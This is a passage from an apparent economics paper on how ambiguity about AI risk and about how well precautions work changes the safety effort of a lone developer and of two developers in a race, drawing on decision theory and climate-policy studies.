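Truman Bewley dropped the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. Under his rule, a decision-maker prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected payoff under every weighting in C. If one option is better under some weightings and worse under others, the decision-maker has no preference between them. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the decision-maker keeps what it already has unless some alternative is better under every weighting.

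Suppose the developer could replace its system with an older design, which it knows would survive with probability 0.74 at the same effort. Its current system is better if D = 0.4 and worse if D = 0.6. A developer that follows Bewley's rule and allows every weighting of these two values keeps the current system. If it had started with the older design, it would have kept that. The table compares Bewley's rule with the other rules.

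| Rule | Value of the current system | Choice when the alternative is worth 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.750 | Current system |
| Smooth ambiguity, logarithmic φ | 0.748 | Current system |
| Robust control, θ = 0.1 | 0.738 | Older design |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 2/3 | 0.733 | Older design |
| Maxmin, every weighting possible | 0.700 | Older design |
| Bewley's incomplete preferences | No single value | Whichever it already uses |

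Bewley's rule gives little guidance where it is most needed, and the outcome then depends on what counts as the status quo. If some candidate probabilities favored pausing and others favored racing, a company that was already racing would keep racing, while an otherwise identical company that had already paused would stay paused. Berger and Marinacci see something similar in climate policy, where the status quo has usually been to wait and see, and uncertainty has long been an excuse for doing nothing.

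*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines Bewley's rule with maxmin. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every weighting in the set C (Bewley's rule), and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's (maxmin). Both tests use the same set C, so a decision-maker can apply maxmin when Bewley's rule doesn't rank the two options.

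Maxmin, smooth ambiguity and robust control also can't describe a developer that dislikes ambiguity about disaster but doesn't mind ambiguity about its profits. An example from Machina and Siniscalchi shows why. Two urns can each pay nothing, a middling sum or $100. In the first, the ambiguity is between nothing and the middling sum, and in the second it is between the middling sum and $100. Many people might mind the ambiguity in the first urn more, because it concerns the worst outcome. But if the middling sum is as good as an even chance of $100, the urns have the same expected utility for every possible mix of balls, so all three rules must value them equally.

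### Equilibrium when players share the ambiguity

A developer in a race must also consider what its rival will do. Game theorists usually keep Nash equilibrium and change only how players value their options. All players face the same ambiguous fact about nature, such as the value of D, and each correctly anticipates the others' strategies. The outcome is an equilibrium if no player can raise its own maxmin or smooth value by changing its strategy alone. Ambiguity about what rivals will do needs a different kind of model.

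A maxmin developer judges each effort by the lower of its payoffs at D = 0.4 and D = 0.6. If developer 2's effort is fixed at 0.5 and some other effort gives developer 1 a higher minimum payoff than 0.5 does, then an effort of 0.5 by each developer is not an equilibrium.

Kajii and Ui, in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (2005), extend this idea to players who also have private information, as developers might from testing their own systems. A player who receives such information updates every probability distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It then judges each action by the worst of the distributions it still considers plausible.

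Players who face the same ambiguity can have different worst cases. Suppose two developers use different safety methods, and an unknown fact about AI systems determines which method works. If enmity is 1, each developer gains only by winning safely, so its worst case is that its own method fails. Under maxmin, each therefore acts as if the other's method is the one that works. If they instead averaged over the possibilities with the same weights, they would act on the same probabilities.

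An equilibrium doesn't always exist. In *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium Existence in Games with Incomplete Information* (2011), Azrieli and Teper considered players who always prefer higher payoffs and whose preferences can otherwise be almost any continuous kind. They found that every game has an equilibrium if and only if all the players are averse to uncertainty, meaning that a coin toss between two equally good strategies is never worse than either. Maxmin, smooth ambiguity with a flattening φ, and robust control all meet this condition. Alpha-maxmin can violate it if α is low, and some games between such players have no equilibrium.

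Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2020), study games with several stages, in which players who use the smooth rule learn from each other's moves. The paper requires each player's strategy to be the best available at every stage, given what the player then believes. To find such strategies, it is enough to consider players who update their beliefs by a modified version of Bayes' rule. The unmodified rule can lead an ambiguity-averse player to abandon a plan that it thought best at the start.

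### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

Some critics see such changes of plan as a reason to deny that ambiguity aversion is rational. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information and letting sunk costs affect decisions.

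The three-colour urn shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman follows maxmin and thinks any mix of black and yellow is possible. She prefers the bet on black or yellow, worth 2/3 of the prize, to the bet on red or yellow, worth 1/3. Somebody then tells her that the ball is not yellow and lets her choose again. If she updates every probability in her set by Bayes' rule, the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, so she switches to red.

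Suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, she wins either way, and if it isn't, she will choose red. Her plan therefore amounts to betting on red or yellow, the bet she likes less. If she foresees this, she will refuse the information even if it is free.

She could instead stick to her original plan whatever she learns. But then her choice between red and black would depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though she knows the ball isn't yellow. That is hard to distinguish from letting a sunk cost affect a decision. Another way of updating would not remove the problem, since Machina and Siniscalchi report that every way of defining preferences after new information leads to inconsistency in some example.

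The oldest objection is Howard Raiffa's, from 1961. Someone may prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". She should then presumably prefer a coin toss between the two bets she chose to a coin toss between the two she rejected. Yet both tosses give an even chance of $100. A follower of maxmin can reply that she doesn't prefer either toss. Combining the two ambiguous bets removes the ambiguity, so her reason for rejecting them separately no longer applies.

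*Economics and Philosophy* published Al-Najjar and Weinstein's article in 2009, together with several replies. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Marciano Siniscalchi argued that the supposedly absurd behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn example, the information would help the woman choose between red and black, but it would also make her want to abandon a plan she preferred. She can foresee this change of mind, and refusing the information protects her plan from it.

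Her refusal is therefore coherent, but it may not be wise. A developer that reasoned the same way might turn down a free test of how dangerous its system was because it disliked how it would act on the result. This is a strong objection to maxmin as advice, but a much weaker one to maxmin as a description of what developers do. The objection is also weak if developers choose their effort once and learn nothing along the way, since they then have no information to refuse.

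Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, partly sides with the critics, agreeing that existing models fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. In his view, a rational person facing ambiguity looks for robust options and does not avoid ambiguity for its own sake. Which options are robust depends on the others available, so such a person may legitimately break the usual rules of consistent choice.

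Other economists defend Ellsberg's choices. Millner and colleagues are persuaded that Savage's axioms need not be the right standard when information is incomplete, inconsistent or missing. They note that people often stick to Ellsberg's choices even after someone points out that these violate the axioms, whereas people often change their minds in other famous puzzles about choice. Savage himself thought his theory applied only to "small worlds", in which a person can imagine every contingency in advance.

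*The ambiguity aversion literature* explains the same choices as a misplaced habit. In daily life, people are right to distrust bets with unknown odds, because whoever offers the bet may have rigged it, and they carry this distrust into experiments where the bets aren't rigged. Nobody has rigged the value of D either, though many of the people who publish estimates of it have an interest in what developers do.

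Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Savage's axioms don't specify how much weight a developer should give each group of experts, although in the worked model that weight can determine whether the developer makes any safety effort.

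## One developer choosing safety effort without a rival

Whether a developer averse to ambiguity takes more precautions against a danger it can't measure depends on what exactly it doesn't know. The reasons are easiest to see in a developer with no rival. It can't lose a race by being careful, so it gives up only money, staff time and performance when it puts effort into safety.

### Safety effort as self-protection

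Economists call spending of this kind self-protection. In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, gives the example of a young person who takes up sport. The exercise is self-protection if it makes a heart attack in old age less likely, and self-insurance if it makes an attack less severe.

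Self-protection is harder to predict, even when everyone knows the odds. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, note that people who are more averse to risk always want more self-insurance but may want less self-protection. This is because a precaution can fail, leaving someone who paid for it worse off than someone who suffered the same loss without paying.

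Jones's work on how much to spend on reducing AI risk is a self-protection model with a single decision-maker. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, sets out its risk function, which in simplified notation is

p(x) = p₀ × (1 − m + m × e^(−ax)).

Here x is spending per person, p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, m is the largest share of the risk that money can remove, and a is how quickly spending works. Lashkari shows that if the risk p is about 1 per cent and people value a life at $10 million, the best budget is about $100,000 per person multiplied by E, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.

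Jones's baseline budget is roughly $13,800 per person. If E were 0.01, a value Lashkari tentatively suggests, the budget would be $1,000. So even a society that knew the exact size of the risk could get its budget wrong by a factor of ten or more if it didn't know how well spending works. Lashkari also raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion and writes down the maxmin version of the problem, but doesn't solve it.

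### The covariance condition

The worked model gives a simple version of that problem. Suppose a lone developer's payoff is

q(s) − s²/2,

its probability of survival minus a cost that rises faster and faster with effort. (This too is an illustration, not a published result.) One more unit of effort raises the chance of survival by Dk and costs s, so a developer that knows D and k chooses s = Dk.

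Suppose first that k = 1 and D is either 0.4 or 0.6. A developer that averages the two with equal weights chooses an effort of 0.5. A maxmin developer that allows any weighting acts as if D were 0.6, because survival is less likely under that value at any effort below 1. It therefore chooses an effort of 0.6.

Now suppose that D = 0.5 and the developer doesn't know whether k is 0.4 or 1. If it averages the two values, it chooses an effort of 0.35. The worst case is now that precautions work badly, so a maxmin developer acts as if k were 0.4 and cuts its effort to 0.2.

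The smooth rule shows what makes the difference. Let Uᵢ(s) be the payoff if candidate i is true, and let s* be the effort that maximises the ordinary average of these payoffs. At s* the average of the slopes, Uᵢ′(s*), is zero. A developer that follows the smooth rule instead maximises the average of φ(Uᵢ(s)), which has a slope equal to the average of φ′(Uᵢ) × Uᵢ′. The average of a product is the product of the two averages plus their covariance. At s* the product of the averages is zero, which leaves

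Cov[φ′(Uᵢ(s*)), Uᵢ′(s*)].

The cost of effort is the same under every candidate, so Uᵢ′ varies only because qᵢ′, the slope of the survival function, varies. The condition for ambiguity aversion to raise effort is therefore

Cov[φ′(Uᵢ(s*)), qᵢ′(s*)] > 0.

For an ambiguity-averse developer, φ′ is largest under the candidates with the lowest survival. The covariance is positive only if effort also tends to help most under those candidates. If effort tends to help least under them, ambiguity aversion lowers effort.

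With two candidates, the sign of the covariance depends only on whether effort helps more under the worse one. With more candidates, the sign can also depend on their weights and on the shape of φ. Alary and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion raises effort whatever the weights if and only if effort never helps less under a candidate with a lower payoff.

The table gives the effort chosen under several rules. The averaging and smooth rules use equal weights, and robust control uses them as its reference weighting.

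| Rule | D is 0.4 or 0.6 (k = 1) | k is 0.4 or 1 (D = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Smooth ambiguity, logarithmic φ | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Robust control, θ = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Maxmin, every weighting possible | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In the second column, lower effort makes disaster more likely whichever candidate is true. When effort falls from 0.35 to 0.2, the probability of disaster rises from 0.43 to 0.46 if k is 0.4, and from 0.33 to 0.40 if k is 1. Ambiguity aversion can still reduce effort because it is a dislike of not knowing the odds, which is different from a dislike of disaster. With no effort, the probability of disaster is 0.5 whatever the value of k, so effort lowers that probability but makes it less certain. When D is the unknown, effort makes disaster both less likely and less uncertain, because the probabilities under the two candidates move closer together as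 effort rises and are equal at full effort.

Ambiguity about background risk also lowers effort. Suppose D = 0.5 and k = 1, and B is either 0 or 0.4. Background risk multiplies the survival probability by 1 − B, so a unit of effort raises that probability by 0.5 if B is 0 and by 0.3 if B is 0.4. An averaging developer chooses an effort of 0.4, and a maxmin developer chooses 0.3. Background risk that was independent of the developers' choices cancelled out of their decisions in the race, but it affects the decision here because effort reduces the developer's payoff by the same amount whether or not a disaster comes from elsewhere.

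When the threshold for preventing disaster is unknown, a maxmin developer may choose either enough effort to meet every possible threshold or none at all. Suppose disaster has probability D if effort is below the threshold and zero otherwise, and the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. In the worst case, any effort below 0.9 falls short of the threshold and has no effect. The developer therefore chooses between no effort, with a worst-case payoff of 1 − D, and an effort of 0.9, with a payoff of 0.595. It chooses 0.9 if D is above 0.405 and no effort if D is lower. An averaging developer that thought every threshold equally likely would choose 0.56 at D = 0.5, and would reduce its effort gradually if D were lower.

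Uncertainty about how well safety effort works can matter even to a developer that doesn't dislike ambiguity. *Should we do more when we know less?* (Li and Peter, 2021) studies this uncertainty under the name technology risk. In the payoff above, it doesn't change the chosen effort, because the survival function is linear in k and only the average k matters. With a curved function like Jones's, it can raise or lower effort. Suppose the probability of disaster is 0.5 × e^(−as). If the developer knows that a is 3, it chooses an effort of 0.42. If a is equally likely to be 1 or 5, it chooses 0.37. But if effort costs a tenth as much, the same uncertainty raises effort from 0.93 to 1. At such high effort, nearly all the danger is gone if a is 5, so most of the remaining danger comes from the possibility that a is 1, in which case more effort still helps.

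### Why Snow and Alary, Gollier and Treich disagree

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection. Alary and colleagues concluded that it tends to reduce self-protection. Both papers use the smooth rule but make different assumptions about what effort does, so their results don't contradict each other.

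Snow's model has two outcomes, loss and no loss. As Alary and colleagues restate his assumption, the probability of loss is f(e) × g(θ), where e is effort and θ is the true candidate. A given effort therefore reduces the probability by the same proportion under every candidate. Effort that cuts the probability by a tenth lowers a 60 per cent risk by six percentage points and a 40 per cent risk by four, so it helps more under the worse candidate. The worked model has this form when D is unknown and k is known.

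Alary and colleagues allow more than two outcomes. Their result that ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection needs four main assumptions, along with a technical one that ensures a well-defined best effort:

- Only the probability of one outcome, the loss, is ambiguous. If the loss doesn't happen, the odds of everything else are known.
- The person has decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that she would pay less to avoid a given gamble if she were richer.
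- Her wealth after the loss is below the "precautionary equivalent" of her wealth otherwise. This is the sure wealth at which an extra dollar would be worth as much to her as it is, on average, in the other outcomes. With only two outcomes, the condition just means that the loss makes her poorer.
- At the effort she would choose if she didn't mind ambiguity, a little more effort lowers the probability of loss equally under every candidate, or by less under the more dangerous ones.

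The last assumption rules out Snow's case. That assumption holds in the worked model when k is unknown, because the candidate with the lower k has both the higher risk and the smaller benefit from effort. The two theorems therefore apply to different kinds of ignorance, and a developer could easily have both. Snow's result also assumes only two outcomes, and *Comparative ambiguity aversion and downside ambiguity aversion* points out that it need not hold with more.

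It is less obvious why ambiguity aversion should reduce effort when effort helps equally under every candidate. In the lone-developer model, ambiguity aversion would then make no difference, because the covariance would be zero. In Alary and colleagues' model, it reduces effort because effort costs money, and money matters more to someone who has just lost a lot of it. Suppose a firm's utility is the logarithm of its wealth and an accident would destroy half of that wealth. A small expense reduces utility twice as much after an accident as it would without one. If ambiguity aversion leads the firm to act as if the probability of an accident were 20 per cent rather than 10, the expected loss of utility from the expense rises by about 9 per cent. The benefit, a fixed reduction in the probability of an accident, is worth the same as before, so the firm spends less.

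The same effect is present in Snow's model, but there it can't outweigh the benefit of effort. Both the benefit and the extra cost of effort after a loss grow in proportion to the danger. A person who doesn't mind ambiguity would make an effort only if the benefit exceeded this extra cost, and in that case it exceeds it by the most under the most dangerous candidate.

How well this reasoning applies to AI depends on the kind of disaster. It applies to a company that would survive an accident but be short of money afterwards. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to need the money. When safety spending reduces only survivors' consumption, a more pessimistic weighting lowers the expected cost of that spending, so ambiguity aversion raises effort even when effort helps equally under every candidate. Jones's model lies between the two cases because people give up consumption before they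 know whether there will be a catastrophe.

Berger replies that the self-protection results of Alary and colleagues cover only a "restricted, rather implausible, range of situations", because people often pay for prevention long before they learn whether it worked. In his model, they pay in one period and face the possible loss in the next. The wealth effect disappears because putting more weight on the bad candidates no longer increases the utility lost by paying.

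Berger's own result depends on how ambiguity aversion changes with the payoff. He calls people ambiguity prudent if they mind a given spread between candidates less when their expected payoffs are higher. For them, effort that lowers the risk equally under every candidate has a second advantage, because it raises all the payoffs and so makes the remaining spread matter less. Ambiguity aversion therefore raises the amount they would pay for that effort. It leaves the amount unchanged if the dislike of a given spread is constant, as with the exponential φ of robust control, and lowers it if the dislike increases with the payoff. Berger concludes that ambiguity-prudent people make more effort whenever effort does not increase the ambiguity. His timing fits companies that pay for safety research before release fairly well, but his conclusion doesn't apply when k is unknown, because effort then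 increases the ambiguity.

### Evidence from climate catastrophe

Climate economists have gone furthest in applying these conditions to a real danger. In the simplest setting, a single decision-maker representing society chooses how much to cut emissions and has no rival.

Millner and colleagues' condition for larger emissions cuts is that cutting helps most under the worst models. This has to hold at every level of cuts, and further cuts must have diminishing net benefits under each model. In one of the two models in their example, the climate doesn't respond to emissions, so cuts cost money and bring no benefit. In the other it does respond, and cuts make severe damage less likely. Ambiguity aversion leads to larger cuts because the second model is the worse one and the only one in which cuts help. A developer would be in the same position if it were unsure whether AI is harmless, or dangerous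 but with precautions that work.

Millner and colleagues then measure how much ambiguity aversion adds to the value of two fixed policies, without solving for the best one. They use DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, with 20 published probability distributions for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. A policy designed to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level is worth a permanent 0.63 per cent rise in consumption to a decision-maker who doesn't mind ambiguity, and 0.76 per cent to the most ambiguity-averse one they consider. These figures assume that ambiguity never resolves, but they barely change if it resolves after 30 years. The assumed damage from high warming matters much more. DICE's standard assumption is that warming of 5°C costs 6.5 per cent of world output. Under an alternative assumption that raises this to 25 per cent, the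 effect of ambiguity aversion becomes large for most degrees of risk aversion.

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, do solve for the best policy. Their basic model has two periods. In the first, society pays for abatement, a, and in the second it may suffer a catastrophe. Expert θ puts the probability of catastrophe at p(a, θ), and society gives each expert a weight. Berger and colleagues measure disagreement between the experts by the variance of their estimates at a given level of abatement:

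σ²(a) = Var[p(a, θ)].

The slope of this variance is twice the covariance between p and the slope of p. Disagreement therefore falls as abatement rises if abatement helps more, on average, under the pessimistic experts' estimates. Their main result is that a decision-maker with constant absolute ambiguity aversion abates more than one who averages the experts' estimates if disagreement falls with abatement, and less if it rises. A decision-maker whose ambiguity aversion decreases with the payoff also abates more when disagreement is constant.

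To find out which case applies, Berger and colleagues used interviews that Kirsten Zickfeld and others conducted with 12 leading climate scientists. The interviewers asked how likely the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards was to collapse at various levels of warming by 2100. One expert didn't answer, and three saw no chance of a collapse. At 2°C of warming, four experts put the probability at 5 per cent or more. At 4°C, three put it at 40 per cent or more, and at 6°C, two put it at 90 per cent. The experts disagreed more at higher levels of warming, so abatement reduces their disagreement.

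Berger and colleagues gave these estimates equal weight in DICE and assumed that a collapse would reduce world output by 20 per cent, a figure they call rather speculative. They gave the decision-maker separate parameters for aversion to risk and aversion to model uncertainty. They define the decision-maker as averse to ambiguity only if its aversion to model uncertainty is greater than its aversion to risk.

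| Case (risk aversion, model uncertainty aversion) | Emissions 2010–2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Reduction from standard DICE | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE, no catastrophe | 3,813 | – | 3.1°C |
| Catastrophe possible (0, 0) | 3,301 | 13.4% | 2.91°C |
| Catastrophe possible (1, 1) | 3,230 | 15.3% | 2.89°C |
| Catastrophe possible (1, 10) | 3,096 | 18.8% | 2.84°C |
| Catastrophe possible (10, 10) | 2,195 | 42.4% | 2.50°C |

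Ambiguity aversion accounts for the difference between the third and fourth rows, about 3.5 percentage points. The possibility of catastrophe alone has a much larger effect. The last row has the largest reduction but involves no ambiguity aversion, since the two parameters are equal.

The effect also depends on the assumed loss. With risk aversion held at 4, raising the other parameter from 0 to 10 cuts emissions by a further 1.3 per cent if a collapse reduces output by 10 per cent, 8.1 per cent if it reduces output by 20 per cent, and 19.8 per cent if it reduces output by 30 per cent.

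Berger and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of preferences from the effect of the experts' disagreement. They invented three sets of expert estimates that stayed the same distance apart at every temperature, so that abatement couldn't reduce the disagreement. Ambiguity aversion then made almost no difference to the benefit of abatement, even with extreme preferences. On this evidence, how the experts disagree matters much more than exactly how a decision-maker feels about disagreement.

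The variance can be misleading, however, if there are more than two experts and ambiguity aversion is strong. Suppose three equally weighted experts put the probability of disaster at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and think that a unit of extra effort would lower it by 0, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The variance falls as effort rises. But a maxmin developer uses only the third expert's estimates. That expert thinks effort reduces the risk by half as much as the three experts estimate on average, so the developer makes less effort than one who averages their estimates. The effort of a very ambiguity-averse developer therefore depends on how much the most pessimistic experts think precautions help.

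For AI, this would require asking each expert for the probability of disaster at several levels of safety effort, because a single estimate of the chance of doom doesn't show how that chance changes with effort. Experts are split between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The second group may think both that the danger is greater and that precautions do less, so the climate result may not carry over. Suppose one candidate has D = 0.6 and k = 0.5 and the other has D = 0.4 and k = 1. The gap between their probabilities of disaster grows from 0.2 at no effort to 0.3 at full effort. A lone developer that gave them equal weight would choose an effort of 0.35, and a maxmin developer would choose 0.30.

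## Two developers facing the same ambiguous risk function

A rival can reverse this result. Suppose two developers compete, and neither knows whether D = 0.6 and k = 0.5 or D = 0.4 and k = 1. If both average the two candidates with equal weights, each makes an effort of 0.24. If both follow maxmin, each makes an effort of 0.33. The pessimism that made a lone developer less careful makes competing developers more careful. (These figures, and the others below from the worked model, are illustrations and not published results.)

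The direction changes because a developer in a race gives up some of its chance of winning when it puts effort into safety. A lone developer gives up money or performance, and the amount is the same whichever candidate is true. But winning is worth less if the winner's system is likely to cause a disaster, so a racing developer that fears the worst has less to lose by being careful.

Both developers face the same ambiguity about the technology, not about each other. Yang (2015), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Players' Ambiguities on External Factors*, argues that ambiguity about external factors is often a bigger problem than ambiguity about other players. Oil companies bidding to explore an offshore field probably know each other well from past dealings, but they don't know how much oil is there. Competing AI developers may be in a similar position, since each can study what the other releases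 but neither can look up the risk function.

### What a lost chance of winning is worth

Take w = 0.3 and e = 1, as before. If both developers make the same effort and candidate i is true, a little more effort changes a developer's expected payoff at the rate

qᵢ′/2 − 0.3qᵢ,

which is the benefit of a safer system minus the cost of a lost chance of winning. A developer that knew candidate i was true would therefore add effort as long as qᵢ′/qᵢ was above 0.6.

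In *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020) study games between maxmin players in general. They show that an equilibrium exists if each player chooses from a continuous, bounded range and each player's worst-case payoff is continuous, and concave in that player's own choice. The race meets these conditions whenever the candidate survival functions are straight lines that don't slope downwards.

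Crespi and colleagues also note that a candidate matters only if it is the worst one for some choices. If one candidate gives the lowest chance of survival at every level of effort, maxmin developers behave as if they knew it was true, and adding more optimistic candidates does not change their behavior.

For the smooth rule, the covariance condition becomes

Cov[φ′(Uᵢ), qᵢ′/2 − 0.3qᵢ] > 0,

evaluated at the effort that both developers would make if they averaged. The condition for a lone developer contained only qᵢ′. The new term, −0.3qᵢ, always pushes towards more effort, because it is highest under the candidates with the lowest survival, which get extra weight.

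With two candidates, the condition is simple. Ambiguity aversion raises effort if the ratio q′/q is larger under the worse candidate, and lowers it if the ratio is smaller. In the worked model the candidate with the larger ratio is the one with the larger value of

k × D/(1 − D),

which is effectiveness multiplied by the odds of disaster when nobody takes precautions. For a lone developer, the corresponding quantity is just k × D.

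These two expressions explain the reversal. The more hopeful candidate has D = 0.4 and k = 1, and the more pessimistic one has D = 0.6 and k = 0.5. For a lone developer, k × D is 0.40 under the hopeful candidate and 0.30 under the pessimistic one, so pessimism lowers effort. For competing developers, k × D/(1 − D) is 0.67 under the hopeful candidate and 0.75 under the pessimistic one, so pessimism raises effort. Pessimism can also raise competitors' effort when precautions are somewhat less effective than this. With the other values unchanged, the pessimistic candidate's k only has to be above 0.44 to raise effort in the race, compared with 0.67 for a lone developer.

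### Unknown danger and unknown effectiveness

Suppose D is either 0.4 or 0.6, and k = 1. Developers who weight the two values equally choose 0.67, as before, while maxmin developers act as if D were 0.6 and choose 1.

Developers who follow the smooth rule with a logarithmic φ add effort until the average of the two ratios qᵢ′/qᵢ has fallen to 0.6. At an effort of 0.68, the ratio is 0.46 if D = 0.4 and 0.74 if D = 0.6, so the average is 0.60. The rule has little effect on effort because the two candidates give similar chances of survival once effort is that high.

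The table gives the equilibrium effort when both developers follow the same rule, including one for optimists.

| Rule | D is 0.4 or 0.6 (k = 1) | k is 0.4 or 1 (D = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Smooth ambiguity, logarithmic φ | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Robust control, θ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Maxmin, every weighting possible | 1 | 0 |
| Best case | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Maxmin is extreme here partly because it allows every possible weighting of the values of D. If the developers were confident that the weight on D = 0.6 was between one-quarter and three-quarters, they would act as if D were 0.55 and choose 0.85. Crespi and colleagues make this kind of adjustment in their games by shrinking the set of possibilities towards a single best guess. They show that, under some regularity conditions, the equilibrium moves smoothly back to the ordinary one as the set shrinks.

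Pessimism may leave developers better off when D is unknown. An onlooker who gives the two values of D equal weight would expect a payoff of 0.42 for each averaging developer and 0.50 for each maxmin developer. The maxmin developers do better because neither tries to win by cutting corners. Each gives up very little by this, since cutting its effort to 0.83 while the other stayed at 1 would raise its expected payoff, by the onlooker's weights, only from 0.500 to 0.504. Crespi and colleagues prove more generally that an equilibrium between maxmin players is always an approximate equilibrium of the game without ambiguity, meaning that no player could gain more by changing its strategy than it loses through its own caution. They also note that players may end up better off than they would be without the ambiguity.

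An unknown k has the opposite effect. This case is realistic because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how effective these are in the long term. Suppose D = 0.5 and k is either 0.4 or 1. Averaging developers act as if k were 0.7 and choose 0.24. Maxmin developers act as if k were 0.4, so the ratio q′/q is 0.4 even before they make any effort. Because this is below 0.6, they make none.

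The probability of disaster is then 0.50 whatever the value of k. With averaging developers, it would be 0.45 if k were 0.4 and 0.38 if k were 1. The onlooker would say that pessimism has cut each developer's expected payoff from 0.29 to 0.25. Neither developer can raise its payoff much alone, because the most it could get against a rival that makes no effort is about 0.251.

Optimists, who judge each effort by the best candidate, do the reverse. If both developers are optimists, they act as if D were 0.4 when it is unknown and choose an effort of 0.17, and they act as if k were 1 when it is unknown and choose 0.67. Yang calls a game between such players an "enterprising game", and a game between maxmin players an "alarmists' game". Yang cites experiments in which people sought ambiguity about as often as they avoided it, and suggests that hopeful guesses about uncertain gains help lead people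 to start new firms. If the founders of AI companies are similarly optimistic, ambiguity about how dangerous AI is would make them less careful, and ambiguity about whether precautions work would make them more careful.

### The same ignorance with and without a rival

Background risk gives the clearest comparison between the two settings. So far it has been independent of the developer's own risk, so it multiplies the chance of survival by the chance that no background disaster occurs. If the two kinds of disaster never happen together, background risk instead subtracts a fixed number of percentage points from the chance of survival. This could happen if a fixed share of AI systems had a hidden flaw that no precaution could remove, while other systems failed only through carelessness.

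Each cell in the table gives the effort of developers who average with equal weights, followed by that of developers who use maxmin. The lone developer's payoff is q(s) − s²/2, as before. Only the direction of change is comparable between the columns, because developers give up different things for effort in the two settings.

| What developers don't know | Lone developer | Two developers in a race |
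|---|---|---|
| Baseline danger: D is 0.4 or 0.6 (k = 1) | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 1 |
| Effectiveness: k is 0.4 or 1 (D = 0.5) | 0.35 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0 |
| Both: D = 0.6 with k = 0.5, or D = 0.4 with k = 1 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| Background risk that subtracts 0 or 0.1 from survival (D = 0.5, k = 1) | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.77 → 0.87 |
| Background risk that multiplies survival by 1 or 0.6 (D = 0.5, k = 1) | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.67 → 0.67 |

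When background risk is subtracted, a unit of effort raises the chance of survival by 0.5 under either candidate risk function. A lone developer cares only about this increase, so ambiguity makes no difference to it. In a race, a higher background risk also makes winning less valuable. Developers then lose less by accepting a lower chance of winning, while effort still improves survival by the same amount, so maxmin developers make more effort.

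When background risk multiplies survival, pessimism makes a lone developer do less, but in a race the risk cancels out. This holds under every rule in the earlier table and at any level of enmity. Bova and colleagues also rely on this cancellation, since their windfall contract scales down winners' and losers' payoffs by a common factor, which by itself does not change behaviour.

In Gan's race model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake, so the risk from a laboratory's rivals multiplies its payoff by a factor it can't change. Ambiguity about only the rivals' risk would therefore not alter the laboratory's choice of speed.

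Competition makes ambiguity aversion more favourable to caution in the last three rows and leaves the direction of its effect unchanged in the first two. With D = 0.5 and k = 1, however, competition itself makes developers less careful, reducing their effort from 1, the level they would set jointly, to 0.67. Ambiguity then raises or lowers that effort.

### Candidates that cross

So far one candidate has been worse than the other at every level of effort between 0 and 1. But one candidate may be worse when effort is low and the other when effort is high. Suppose AI is either very dangerous but controllable, with q = 0.4 + 0.6s, or less dangerous but unaffected by precautions, with q = 0.7. The lines cross at an effort of 0.5.

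Below 0.5, a maxmin developer fears that AI is controllable and that its own precautions are too weak. Above 0.5, it fears that precautions are useless and that it is giving up its chance of winning for nothing. Both developers therefore choose 0.5, where the chance of survival is 0.7 whether or not precautions work.

We can check that this is an equilibrium by changing one developer's effort slightly. More effort would lower its chance of winning without improving its worst case. With less effort, it would gain 0.7w per unit from a better chance of winning but lose 0.6/2 = 0.3 in safety, so reducing effort isn't worthwhile as long as w is at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

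An averaging developer instead acts on q = 0.55 + 0.3s, and its effort depends heavily on how decisive safety is for winning.

| Decisiveness (w) | Effort when both average | Effort when both use maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

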